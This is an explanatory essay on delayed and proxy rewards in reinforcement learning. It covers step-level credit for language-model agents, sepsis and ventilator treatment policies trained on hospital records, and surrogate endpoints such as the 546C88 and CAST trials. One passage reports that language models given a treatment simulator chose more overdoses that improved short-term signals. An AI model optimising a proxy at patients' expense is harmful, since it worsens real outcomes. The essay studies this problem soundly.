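In the maze, the disadvantage of giving one score per run depended on how many of the turns mattered. When all of them did, training took about as long either way. This qualifies the common explanation that long runs are the problem. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) points out that the same action can get different final returns in different runs, and that this variance can grow exponentially with the length of the run. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, likewise describes a single final reward as sparser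 and noisier per step as runs lengthen.

Pernot and Retault trained a small network in a maze, which is very different from a working agent's setting, and nobody has measured ρ in a real language-model agent. Pernot and Retault also left out of their training-step count the extra runs that the turn-level method used to estimate how good each position was.

### Giving each step its own credit

*ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the final score and adds a separate score for each turn. A second language model reads the task, up to five earlier turns, and the turn being scored with its result. It labels whether the turn respected the task's requirements, used what the agent already knew, and made progress. In one example, the agent has to remove a song from every playlist. It deletes the song from one playlist but loses track of another it has already seen. The turn gets +0.5 for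 progress and −0.6 for misusing information, or −0.1 in total. A turn that breaks a core requirement gets −0.9, however much progress it makes.

This method was compared with GRPO and two other ways of crediting steps. G2PO compares runs that pass through the same state, and TRIAGE uses a judge that gives each turn a single label. The scores below are averages over three sets of agent tasks, for models with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters.

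| Training method | 4 billion | 9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one score per run | 46.3 | 55.2 |
| G2PO | 40.5 | 53.7 |
| TRIAGE | 44.5 | 59.7 |
| ProCAP | 50.4 | 65.1 |

ProCAP beat GRPO at both sizes, but three of the six results for step-level methods are below GRPO's. More detailed credit helps only if it is accurate. Another method compares actions taken from the same state in different runs. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that if few runs pass through a state, this comparison is based on very few examples.

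Some reward signals don't require a judge. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) found that failed tool calls left in an agent's history make it less likely to finish the rest of the task. Yet two runs with the same result get the same reward, however many failed calls they contain. The paper adds a score for how cleanly the run executed, taken directly from the tools' responses. This score still covers the whole run, but it can be used to rank eight runs that all succeeded or all failed.

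ProCAP's judge sees no later turns, so its score is a forecast. Damage that surfaces 20 turns later counts only if the final score reflects it. On a sample of 400 turns, the judge agreed with labels from another AI system 74.2% of the time. Zhong and colleagues also tried showing the judge the next five turns, which did not reliably help. The smaller model's success rate on one set of tasks rose from 51.3% to 54.5% when the judge did not see the agent's reasoning, but fell from 51.5% to 49.7% when it did.

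A more direct way to find an action's effect is to go back and try something else. Under the conditions Zhang sets out, the experimenter restores the environment to the moment before the action, runs the action and an alternative from there, following the same policy afterwards, and averages the difference in final score over many repeats. Developers can do this in some software environments, but nobody can return a patient to the second night and try a lower dose.

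### Long-term rewards for sepsis patients

*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (Lu, Shahn and colleagues, 2020) tested late rewards on real hospital records. The algorithm is now old, but the problems they found came as much from the data as from the method. The records covered the first 72 hours of intensive care for 7,956 patients with sepsis, divided into one-hour steps. At each step, the policy chose one of five dose levels for vasopressors (drugs such as norepinephrine) and one of five for intravenous fluids, giving 25 possible actions. A neural network estimated q(s, a) for each action, and the policy chose the action with the highest estimate.

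A separate model predicted a patient's risk of death within 30 days, and the short-term reward was the hourly fall in the log-odds of that risk. If the predicted risk fell from 20% to 18% in an hour, the reward was about 0.13. This is a better short-term reward than a point for blood pressure because it includes a forecast of a later outcome.

The long-term rewards depended only on patients' condition at the end of their stay or afterwards. They combined the final SOFA score, a hospital measure of organ failure, with survival to one year. A constant, C, set the balance between the two. When C was high, only survival time counted, but when it was low, the SOFA score also mattered a lot among patients who lived for more than a year.

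Policies trained on the long-term rewards recommended high fluid doses more often than the short-term policy did at every value of C, and at C = 100 they recommended the maximum dose 40% of the time. The policies also changed considerably with C, so a different view of how much organ function matters relative to survival could lead to very different treatment.

Training on the long-term reward also gave less stable results. Lu and colleagues trained each version five times from different random starting points, and the recommended doses varied much more between the five policies when the reward was long-term. The network gave all five similar estimated values, so the estimates didn't show which of these quite different ways to treat patients was best.

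None of this proves that the long-term policies would have harmed anyone. Lu and colleagues say that no ground truth exists to show which policy is right. They also selected policies differently for each type of reward. For the short-term reward, they picked the best of the five policies using *off-policy evaluation*, which estimates from existing records how a new policy would do. That was not feasible for the long-term rewards, so they used the network's own value estimates, which may favour a policy whose treatments the network overestimates.

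Still, instability is unsurprising given the sample size. Even a trial that randomly assigned all 7,956 patients to one of two policies would have had only about a 59% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 22% mortality. The network's task was harder, because it had to rank 25 actions in each state using records in which doctors had chosen the doses for their own reasons.

A short-term reward did not make the policies trustworthy either. Among the least ill patients, those with SOFA scores below 5, policies trained on it were five to seven times as likely as doctors to give vasopressors. For the sickest patients, they rarely recommended the maximum doses that doctors commonly gave. Lu and colleagues suspect that the models did not properly account for how ill each patient was. Lengthening the time step from one hour to four also raised the frequency of vasopressor doses by 40%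 and cut the use of fluids alone by 34%. With a different type of network summarising the patients' histories, longer steps led to more high fluid doses instead.

### Leaving past treatment out of the state

The study's clearest result came from removing treatment history. In the main version, the policy's state included the total dose of each drug so far. When Lu and colleagues removed these totals, average recommended doses rose 1.6 to 1.8 times for vasopressors and 1.7 to 3.1 times for fluids, and the policy recommended some vasopressor at every time point. Three earlier sepsis models of the same type had also left out treatment history.

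Fluids and vasopressors can both do harm that builds up. Too much fluid can collect in the lungs, and vasopressors can damage the heart and circulation. If the state contains only current measurements, a patient who has had 6 hours of the vasopressor norepinephrine can look the same as one who has had 60, and the policy must then give both patients the same dose.

The records make this worse, because doctors give less of the drug to patients who have already had a lot of it. Suppose 200 patients in the invented hospital have identical measurements. Another heavy dose raises survival by 2 points for those who have had little of the drug and lowers it by 4 points for those who have had a lot.

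| | Little of the drug so far | A lot of the drug so far | All patients with these measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another heavy dose | 90 patients, 82% survive | 10 patients, 56% survive | 100 patients, 79.4% survive |
| No heavy dose | 30 patients, 80% survive | 70 patients, 60% survive | 100 patients, 66% survive |

Giving the heavy dose to all 200 patients would lower survival by 0.4 points on average, compared with giving it to none. But without the treatment history, training has only the last column, where the dose seems to raise survival by 13.4 points because doctors mostly gave it to patients who were likely to do well anyway. A policy that learns from this column will give a heavy dose every hour, so patients who had little exposure will end up with a lot.

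The reward in this example is survival itself, so waiting for a later outcome would not correct the mistake. The deaths are fully counted in the data, but they can't be linked to the accumulated dose because the state doesn't include it. Adding it fixes the invented example completely. In real records, it fixes only the part of the problem that comes from past treatment, because doctors also respond to things nobody wrote down.

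### When the wait is worth it

Rewarding survival at 90 days removes the error of scoring a proxy, which more data cannot correct. But it also delays learning, adds sampling noise and makes credit assignment harder. Including more patients reduces the delay and the noise, but it helps with credit assignment only where the records contain what the doctors were responding to.

A hospital choosing between two policies can roughly estimate whether deaths or blood pressure would be the better guide. Suppose the policies' true death rates are 20% and 22%, and the hospital can randomly assign 500 patients to each. If it picks the policy with fewer deaths, it will be right about 78% of the time, even though a difference that small would reach statistical significance only about one time in eight. If the policies' average blood pressures differ by 5 mmHg, the hospital can almost certainly identify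 the higher one with the same number of patients. Blood pressure is therefore the better guide if the hospital is more than 78% sure that the policy with the higher pressure is also the safer one. With 6,500 patients in each group, counting deaths picks the right policy more than 99% of the time, so the hospital would have to be more than 99% sure of that link for blood pressure to be the better guide.

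## When can an early measurement stand in for a late outcome?

A hospital that rewards improvements in blood pressure instead of survival needs good evidence that improving blood pressure also improves survival. Clinical trial researchers have faced this problem for decades, and they call the early measurement a *surrogate endpoint*. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a stand-in for directly measuring patients' wellbeing, ability to function or survival. Estimates of the share of trials that use a surrogate as their main outcome range from 20% to 78%, depending on the field and the exact definition. Surrogates allow trials to be shorter and smaller, so these trials tend to provide less information about harms.

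Some surrogates work well. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) gives the example of long-term high blood pressure. Lowering it doesn't make anyone feel better straight away, but large trials showed that it prevents heart attacks and strokes. The makers of a new blood pressure drug therefore need only show that the drug lowers blood pressure. A similar shortcut failed badly in septic shock, where doctors want to raise blood pressure.

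### A shock drug that passed its early test

During septic shock, the body makes too much nitric oxide, which relaxes blood vessels and so lowers blood pressure. The drug 546C88 blocks the enzymes that produce it. *Arginine-Based Inhibitors of Nitric Oxide Synthase* (Víteček, Lojek and colleagues, 2012) reviews the early studies in patients, which found that the drug raised blood pressure and reduced or removed the need for norepinephrine. One study also found that the heart pumped less blood.

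A trial with 312 patients then compared up to 72 hours of the drug with a placebo. Its main measure was whether the shock had resolved at 72 hours. Verghis, Blackwood and colleagues (2023) report in *Heterogeneity of surrogate outcome measures used in critical care studies* that the drug did significantly better on this measure. Survival was similar in both groups. Patients on the drug again had lower cardiac output (the amount of blood the heart pumps per minute) and less oxygen reaching their tissues, but the investigators saw no serious consequences.

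The next trial enrolled 797 patients in 124 intensive care units, and its main measure was survival at 28 days. According to the trial's report, *Multiple-center, randomized, placebo-controlled, double-blind study* (2004), 259 of 439 patients on the drug died (59%), compared with 174 of 358 on placebo (49%). That is about one extra death for every ten patients treated. The trial stopped early after an independent safety board reviewed the results.

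| | Smaller trial | Larger trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 312 | 797 |
| Longest treatment | 72 hours | 7 days, later 14 days |
| Target for mean arterial pressure | 70 mmHg | 70 to 90 mmHg |
| Main measure | Shock resolved at 72 hours | Alive at day 28 |
| Result on that measure | Better on the drug | 41% alive on the drug, 51% on placebo |

Patients in the larger trial could receive the drug for much longer than those in the smaller one, and their doctors could aim for a higher blood pressure. Either difference may have caused some of the deaths. The smaller trial may also have missed a harm that was already there. With 156 patients in each group, it had only about a 43% chance of detecting a rise in mortality from 49% to 59%, the increase seen in the larger trial.

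The causes of death suggest that the drug had two opposing effects. Deaths from multiple organ failure were less common on the drug, but a higher proportion of deaths were cardiovascular. The review *Therapeutic Strategies for High-Dose Vasopressor-Dependent Shock* suggests that the drug may have narrowed the blood vessels too much. Some patients may have died of heart failure before their other organs could fail, in which case the drop in deaths from multiple organ failure overstates the drug's benefit.

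The same review describes a trial of a similar drug in 398 patients whose shock came from a failing heart. Blood pressure rose there too, with no clinical benefit, and that trial also stopped early.

Dünser and colleagues analyzed the placebo group of the 797-patient trial and found more deaths among patients on larger doses of vasopressors. The trial's comparison between 546C88 and placebo is stronger evidence, because it assigned patients to the drug at random rather than by how ill they were.

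### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known failure of a surrogate comes from cardiology. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and drugs such as encainide and flecainide can suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them saves lives.

The investigators first gave each patient a drug to see whether it suppressed their extra heartbeats. By March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 patients, and one of three drugs had worked in 1,727 of them (75%). Only these patients went on to the randomised comparison with placebo, so everyone in it had already had the desired response to treatment.

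The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) states that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7%) over an average of ten months, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

Most of the extra deaths in CAST came from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to control. The milder events (fainting, heart failure, angina and non-fatal heart attacks) were about as common on the drugs as on placebo, so a designer who added them all to the reward would still have missed the harm. The investigators could not explain why more patients died. With 546C88, by contrast, the fall in cardiac output was visible within three days.

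Surrogates can also fail to show a benefit. Ellenberg describes a trial in which interferon gamma protected patients with a rare immune disease against serious infections, although the laboratory markers researchers expected it to improve did not change. A policy trained to improve those markers would not have been rewarded for using the drug.

### Prentice's condition

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out what a surrogate must satisfy to replace the late outcome. Write T for the treatment, S for the early measurement and Y for the late outcome. The central condition is

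P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

For an early measurement S to stand in for a late outcome Y, knowing the treatment must not help predict Y once S is known. If S is blood pressure at hour 72 and Y is survival, patients with the same pressure must have the same chance of survival whether they got the drug or the placebo. S must also predict Y, since a measurement unrelated to survival could not replace it.

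A correlation between S and Y satisfies only the second requirement. Patients with better pressure may tend to live longer, but that doesn't show what happens when a particular drug improves their pressure. The drug may also affect survival in other ways. Or a third factor, such as the severity of the infection, may cause both low pressure and death, in which case correcting the pressure might not improve survival.

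A hypothetical drug shows how a correlation can mislead. It raises the share of patients who reach their target blood pressure from 40% to 60%. Patients who reach the target have a survival rate 25 percentage points higher than those who don't, so if reaching the target causes this difference, the drug adds 0.20 × 25 = 5 points to overall survival. But the drug also weakens the heart, which lowers every patient's chance of survival by 15 points, so overall survival falls by 10 points.

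| | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who reach the target pressure | 40% | 60% |
| Survival among those who reach it | 75% | 60% |
| Survival among those who don't | 50% | 35% |
| Survival overall | 60% | 50% |

The drug improves blood pressure, and better blood pressure goes with better survival, yet the drug kills one patient in ten. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. Patients on the drug who reach the target still have a survival rate 25 points higher than the others, so the correlation is no weaker, and rechecking it during the trial would not reveal the harm. The harm does show up in a test of Prentice's condition, because patients who reach the target have a 75% chance of survival on placebo and 60% on the drug.

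That check requires survival data from patients who took the drug, which the surrogate was meant to make unnecessary. Researchers can instead test a surrogate on older treatments and assume it will work for the next one. Ellenberg warns that a surrogate suited to one class of treatments may fail for another that works by a different mechanism. For instance, norepinephrine and 546C88 both raise blood pressure, but through different chemistry.

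Intensive care researchers often lack even the evidence from older treatments. Verghis and colleagues note that few datasets contain both a surrogate and the corresponding clinical outcome. In a sample of 58 intensive care trials, they counted 294 different outcome measures other than death and quality of life. Fourteen of the trials used the SOFA score, but they measured it at many different times. Some designers also build rewards from this score. Verghis and colleagues ask how a change in the score by day 3 would translate into deaths by day 60, and call for researchers to validate such measures.

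Even with a good surrogate, researchers must choose how to score it, and that choice can strongly affect how large a treatment's benefit appears. Ellenberg asks whether they should count the size of the change in a marker, the time it stays normal, or the share of patients who reach a given level. The invented dosing program counts hours in range, so an hour at a pressure of 61 scores the same as an hour at 69, while an hour at 59 scores nothing.

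### Combining several early measurements

If blood pressure misses the damage to the heart, the hospital could measure the heart too. The economist Susan Athey and her colleagues developed this idea into the *surrogate index*, which combines several early measurements into one forecast of the late outcome. It requires historical records that include both the early measurements and the late outcome, and a new trial that so far has only the early measurements. The researchers use the records to estimate

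index = E[Y | S₁, S₂, …, Sₖ]

which is the average late outcome among patients with a given set of early measurements. They then calculate the index for every patient in the new trial and compare the averages of the two treatment groups. In practice they would also include facts from before treatment, such as age.

Suppose the invented hospital's records yield this formula for the percentage chance of survival:

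index = 56 + 25 (if pressure reached the target) − 30 (if cardiac output is low at hour 72)

On placebo, 40% of patients reach the target and 20% have low cardiac output, so the average index is 56 + 10 − 6 = 60. On the drug, 60% reach the target and 70% have low output, so the average is 56 + 15 − 21 = 50. After three days, the index shows the ten-point loss, whereas pressure alone would have predicted a five-point gain.

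The index would also reveal the loss with far fewer patients. By the usual calculation for 80% power, a trial that counts deaths needs about 385 patients in each group to detect this difference. A trial that uses the index needs about 50, provided the formula is exactly right and the two measurements vary independently. It needs fewer because some patients with identical measurements live and others die, and this variation adds noise to a count of deaths but not to the index.

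These benefits depend on two assumptions. One is *surrogacy*, Prentice's condition applied to the whole set of measurements. Together, the measurements must capture every route by which the treatment affects survival. If cardiac output reflected only a third of the damage to the heart, the average index on the drug would be 60 instead of 50, and the drug would appear to make no difference.

*Comparability* means that the early measurements predict the outcome in the new trial just as they did in the records. In the records, most patients with low cardiac output may have had weak hearts before they fell ill. The drug causes low output in people whose hearts were sound. They may recover better or worse than the patients in the records, so the 30-point penalty could be too large or too small even if cardiac output is the right thing to measure.

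### Why a new policy strains both assumptions

In a drug trial, researchers choose a treatment first and then use the index to judge it. A learning algorithm that receives the index as its reward searches for treatments that raise the index. It may find combinations of drugs and fluids that doctors rarely tried, and these may affect patients in ways that none of the measurements capture. Surrogacy may therefore hold reasonably well for the doctors' usual treatments but fail for the one the algorithm picks.

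The search also favours policies whose index is too high. Suppose the algorithm compares 20 policies with the same true survival, and the index for each is off by an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The policy with the highest index will on average look 5.6 points better than it is. If the errors come from harms that the index doesn't measure, enrolling more patients won't reduce them.

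A new policy makes patients less comparable to those in the old records because it changes which patients end up with which measurements. The old records may include few patients who had both good blood pressure and 72 hours of heavy doses, so the formula's forecasts for such patients would rest on little evidence.

The forecast also depends on the care that follows the measurement. In the records, doctors treated patients as usual after hour 72, and the formula includes the effects of that treatment. If the program keeps control of the dose until day 10, a forecast made at hour 72 no longer describes what will happen to the patient.

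The hospital can reduce these problems by continuing to record deaths under the new policy and refitting the formula with the new data. Manyara and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers who use a surrogate as a trial's main outcome consider collecting the outcome that matters as a secondary one. Several algorithms update continuously, acting on early signals while the late outcomes are pending.

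### Learning while the outcome is pending

*Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* (Mann, Gowal and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of an online bookshop that wants to recommend e-books that customers will finish within 90 days. New books arrive daily, and a forecaster that waits for outcomes has no data on a book for its first three months. But after one day, the shop knows the furthest page each customer has reached.

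Their method splits the forecast into two parts:

P(finishes | book) = sum over page ranges of P(finishes | page range) × P(page range | book)

The shop can update the right-hand factor separately for each book after a day. It must wait 90 days to update the left-hand factor, but because that factor is the same for every book, data on old books help with new ones.

Let D be the delay, counted as the number of forecasts made before an outcome arrives, and N the number of different items. Regret here means the forecaster's extra prediction error compared with the best possible forecaster. Without the proxy, regret can grow in proportion to D × N, because the forecaster may have to wait out the delay again for each item. With the two-part forecast, Mann and colleagues prove that expected regret is at most of the order of

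(D + 1)mk × ln(T/k) + kN × ln(T/N)

where k is the number of values the proxy can take, m the number of possible outcomes and T here the total number of forecasts. The delay and the number of items now appear in separate terms, so regret grows with D + N. For a delay of 1,000 forecasts and 500 items, D × N is 500,000 and D + N is 1,500, although the other factors in the bounds make the real gap smaller.

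The large gap arises when items arrive in an unfavourable order, such as when one popular new book needs many forecasts in a short time. If items arrive at random from a fixed mix, the regret of a forecaster without the proxy also grows with D + N.

The proof assumes that the outcome depends on the item only through the proxy. This is Prentice's condition, with the item in place of the treatment. The condition would fail for a novel with a gripping opening and a dull middle, because customers who read far on the first day would be less likely than usual to finish.

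Mann and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption fails. In simulations with 1,000 forecasts and a delay of 100, they replaced some or all of the proxy readings with random noise. When 75% of the readings were useful, the two-part forecaster could beat one that ignored the proxy, but only if the items came in an unfavourable order. When all the readings were noise, the two-part forecaster did worse in most cases.

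They then used real data on software projects and on purchases from an online marketplace. In both cases, their proxies were not always informative enough, so they added a correction that depends on the individual item. The corrected forecaster beat both the plain two-part version and the one without a proxy. But the correction must be fitted to late outcomes, so it can't help with an item too new to have any.

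### Acting on early signals

Some systems have to choose what to do as well as forecast outcomes. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) studies podcast recommendations at Spotify as a bandit problem, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options and sees results only for the ones it chose. The options are podcasts, and the reward is the number of days on which a user listens to a podcast in the 60 days after discovering it.

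The algorithm starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over how listening develops during the 60 days, which it learns from older podcasts. As each day's listening data arrive, it updates its estimate of every podcast's 60-day average and the uncertainty of that estimate. It chooses what to recommend by Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible value for each podcast from the updated distribution and picks the podcast with the highest value. Podcasts with uncertain estimates therefore still get some recommendations, so the algorithm is less likely to settle too soon on one that only looks best in the early data.

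Zhang and colleagues prove that, apart from a small rounding error,

average regret per user on day t ≤ e^(−V(t)) × (bound for an algorithm that waits for the full reward)

where V(t) measures how much the partial data reveal about the true average reward, beyond what completed 60-day records already show. If early listening is uninformative, V is 0 and the bound is the same as for waiting. If V is 0.69, the bound is half as large.

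They also ran simulations with 200 real podcasts and compared four versions of the algorithm:

| What the algorithm learns from | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether the user returned on day two | Regret kept building up throughout |
| The full reward, after 60 days | About as bad as the day-two version until day 60, then much better |
| All listening so far | Much less regret in the first 60 days than waiting |
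| The full reward, known at once (impossible in practice) | Slightly better than using all listening so far |

The prior accounted for most of this success. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with an uninformative one, the algorithm that used all listening so far did about as badly as the one that waited.

In another simulation, a new podcast replaced the oldest of 60 every day. Waiting for the full reward did no better than relying on day-two listening, because a podcast was leaving the catalogue by the time its first full rewards came in. The algorithm that used all listening so far had less than half the regret of either approach. A hospital whose treatments and patients keep changing could face the same problem if it waits for 90-day survival results.

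Spotify then ran a two-month test on its recommendation service, which hundreds of millions of people use. The existing system already aimed at 60-day listening but learned only from completed 60-day records. The new version also used partial records. For recently released podcasts, discoveries per recommendation shown rose by nearly 30%, and listening days over the next 60 days rose by more than 50%. Across all podcasts, listening days rose by 7%, while discoveries fell slightly.

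The podcast test is strong evidence that partial records can speed up learning about a late outcome. It is weaker evidence about the full algorithm, because the tested version always showed the podcasts with the highest estimates and did no deliberate exploration. Podcasts are also an unusually easy case. Listening on day 5 counts toward the 60-day total, so the early signal measures part of the reward itself, whereas resolved shock is not part of survival.

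Survival data can also provide partial records before day 28. A death on day 4 already determines that patient's 28-day survival result, and Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier bandit algorithm that learns from how long each person has survived so far. A hospital using such an algorithm could learn from its first deaths before day 28. It would still get no early information about a harm like the kidney failures in the invented case if nothing measurable changed before day 10.

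A misleading early signal is more dangerous than an uninformative one, because the proof assumes that the prior is correct. Suppose a hospital's past records lead it to expect, from blood pressure alone, that the invented drug raises survival by 5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The drug actually lowers survival by 10 points. If the deaths match the true rates and the hospital divides patients equally between drug and placebo, it needs final outcomes for about 150 patients in each group before it estimates that the drug lowers survival. At two admissions a day, that takes about five months, plus the wait for the last outcomes. An algorithm that favoured the drug in the meantime would need even more patients, because few of them would get the placebo. If the hospital had trusted blood pressure less and used a standard deviation of 8 points, it would have needed only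 about 40 patients in each group.

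## What do treatment policies learn from short-term and long-term rewards?

*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) warns that a policy rewarded only for reaching blood pressure targets might overdose patients with vasopressors and harm them in the long term. The paper gives this as an example of how a simple reward can go wrong and does not report an experiment. The trial of 546C88, a drug that raised blood pressure and increased deaths, makes the danger believable, although doctors set the doses, not a learning algorithm.

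A direct test would be to train one policy on blood pressure alone and another on survival, then compare the patients treated under each. Nobody appears to have done this. Researchers have instead trained policies on old hospital records with various rewards and compared the doses the policies recommend.

### A penalty for low blood pressure

*Analysis of Reward Formulation Based on Mean Arterial Pressure in Reinforcement Learning* (Drudi, Mollura and Barbieri, 2023) came closest to testing the warning. The researchers trained two policies on 20,496 intensive care stays of patients with sepsis. One policy received 100 points if the patient was alive at 90 days and lost 100 if the patient had died. The other had the same reward but also lost one point at each four-hour step for every mmHg that mean arterial pressure was below 65.

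The penalty for a patient whose pressure stayed at 55 for all 72 hours would total 180 points, almost as much as the 200-point difference between survival and death. The reward does not account for the dose needed to raise the pressure.

For patients with low pressure, the two policies recommended quite different treatment:

| Recommended treatment | Rewarded for survival only | Also penalised for low pressure |
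|---|---|---|
| Moderate vasopressor dose (0.08 to 0.20 µg/kg/min) | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Moderately high dose (0.20 to 0.45) | 12.6% | 23% |
| High dose (above 0.45) | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| No intravenous fluid | 5.5% | 27.8% |

The penalty raised the share of recommendations above 0.20 from about 21% to 37%, which is the direction Gottesman and colleagues feared. But doctors gave these patients no vasopressor 67.3% of the time, while the policy rewarded only for survival recommended at least a moderate dose 60% of the time. Most of the shift towards vasopressors therefore happened without any reward for blood pressure.

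Drudi and colleagues regard the higher doses as a good sign because the policy with the penalty had the higher estimated value, 88.6 against 86.0. Both figures are lower bounds from off-policy evaluation, but they are still hard to believe. Ignoring discounting, a value of 86 means that about 7% of patients die, whereas the optimistic estimate for the doctors' own treatment, 56.4, means that about 22% do. Changing fluids and vasopressors is unlikely to prevent two-thirds of deaths.

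The experiment can't show which policy is safer. The survival-only policy recommended the maximum fluid dose 48% of the time, and too much fluid can also harm patients.

### Survival at 90 days

The survival-only reward came from *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018), which trained a policy called the AI Clinician to choose doses of fluids and vasopressors. In a separate set of records, mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given the doses the policy recommended. Three of the paper's five authors also signed the warning about blood pressure.

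Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) later defended the design in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They explain that they chose 90-day survival because it matters to patients, and that improving short-term measurements can worsen survival. In one trial they cite, patients whose ventilators gave larger breaths had better oxygen levels at first, but more of them died. The evidence of such harm is weaker for blood pressure, and they acknowledge that trials of different pressure targets in sepsis had found no difference in mortality.

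The main objection to their reward is that it does not reward the policy for treating low blood pressure unless the records link that treatment to survival. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, argue that this can teach a policy to leave low pressure untreated, or to give vasopressors to patients whose pressure is normal. The four-hour steps add to the problem because, if a patient's pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within the same step, the record may show a normal average pressure alongside a dose of the drug.

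Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the system with hourly steps and records from 5,366 patients. Their version recommended no treatment for one patient during a 15-hour period, although the patient's blood pressure was below 65 for much of that time. Komorowski and colleagues reply that this was a different model trained on a much smaller group, and that one patient proves little. The patient's doctors had also tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours, so the chart may be missing something important.

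The example is weak evidence about the original AI Clinician, but the objection to the reward is still valid. A policy that learns only from deaths needs enough data to show that severely low blood pressure is dangerous. Komorowski and colleagues partly guard against this problem by limiting the policy to treatments that doctors gave fairly often.

The AI Clinician was trained on a long-term reward, yet on average it recommended higher doses of vasopressors and less fluid than doctors gave. Drudi and colleagues' survival-only policy used the same reward and also favoured vasopressors, but it recommended a lot of fluid. This suggests that the reward alone does not determine the treatment, although the two results cover different groups of patients, since Drudi and colleagues reported doses only for those with low blood pressure.

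### Organ scores and predicted deaths

Other researchers have added rewards during treatment, so that the policy does not have to learn everything from the final outcome. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, used the SOFA score of organ failure and blood lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen. At each four-hour step except the last, the reward is

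r = −0.025 × [SOFA unchanged and above 0] − 0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

The bracket equals 1 when its condition is true and 0 otherwise. The tanh function keeps the lactate term between −2 and 2, however much lactate changes. At the end, the policy gains 15 points if the patient survived the intensive care stay and loses 15 if not.

Suppose a patient's SOFA score falls from 8 to 6 and lactate falls from 4 to 3 millimoles per litre. The total reward is 1.77, with 0.25 from the SOFA score and 1.52 from lactate. The one-point fall in lactate adds about as much to the reward as a 12-point fall in SOFA would, on a scale that runs only to 24. Lactate can therefore easily dominate what people often call a SOFA reward.

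Because the lactate term is capped, the order of changes also matters. If lactate falls by one point in each of four steps, the policy earns 6.1 reward points before discounting. If lactate then rises by four points in a single step, the policy loses only 2.0. This leaves the policy with a net gain of 4.1 reward points, even though the patient's lactate is back where it started.

Raghu and colleagues set the constants so that these rewards would not overwhelm the reward for survival. Their policy used vasopressors sparingly, much as doctors did. The reward could explain this, since the original SOFA score rises when a patient needs vasopressors. But any norepinephrine dose above 0.1 µg/kg/min receives the worst cardiovascular score, so doses of 0.15 and 0.6 score the same.

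Peng, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the hand-picked constants with a forecast. They trained a neural network to predict the probability of death, p, from a patient's current measurements, and rewarded each fall in the log-odds:

r = log(p before / (1 − p before)) − log(p after / (1 − p after))

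Lu and colleagues' short-term reward was of the same kind. It can combine many measurements, but it rises when the forecast becomes more favorable, whether or not the patient's prospects have improved. Peng and colleagues report that their network was right 73.1% of the time, which is hard to interpret because 88% of the patients survived.

| Reward | Scored during treatment | Scored at the end | What it leaves out |
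|---|---|---|---|
| AI Clinician | Nothing | Survival at 90 days, ±100 | Lasting damage in survivors |
| Raghu and colleagues | SOFA and lactate | Survival of the intensive care stay, ±15 | Deaths after intensive care |
| Peng and colleagues | Predicted risk of death | Nothing | Harm that doesn't change the prediction |
| Drudi and colleagues | Pressure below 65 mmHg | Survival at 90 days, ±100 | The dose, and lasting damage in survivors |

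In *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to recommend sepsis treatment. They kept Raghu and colleagues' constants and the 15 points for survival, and added a penalty for departing from treatment guidelines.

Before that training, they gave three older language models a simulator that predicted how a patient would respond to each dose. In 725 past stays, the share of overdoses rose for all three, though the largest rise was only from 2.18% to 2.87%. Wu and colleagues conclude that untrained models may choose doses that improve short-term signals but worsen later outcomes. When they also gave the models advice from sepsis guidelines, overdoses fell below the original level for all three.

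Some designers now include the potential harms of treatment in the reward. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a simulated sepsis task whose reward combines a smoothed SOFA score with a penalty for aggressive vasopressor use. The penalty applies as soon as the policy gives a heavy dose, before any harm is visible. But designers have to choose its size, and too large a penalty would teach the policy to withhold a drug that patients need.

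### Rewards for ventilator settings

Mechanical ventilators keep patients breathing, but they can injure the lungs, and the damage may take days to appear. Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy called DeepVent to choose settings for the first 72 hours. Its final reward is +1 if the patient is alive at 90 days and −1 if not. In between, it earns rewards for changes in a modified Apache II score, which measures how far a patient's vital signs and blood tests are from normal. (The printed formula rewards a rising score, which would mean a sicker patient, but the text describes the reward as encouraging improvement.)

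Kondrup and colleagues present DeepVent as learning to maximise 90-day survival, but they use a discount factor of 0.75 with four-hour steps, which gives an effective horizon of only 16 hours. The survival reward comes at the last step, so at the first of 18 decisions its weight is 0.75^17, or less than 1%. With a discount factor of 0.99, the weight would be about 84%.

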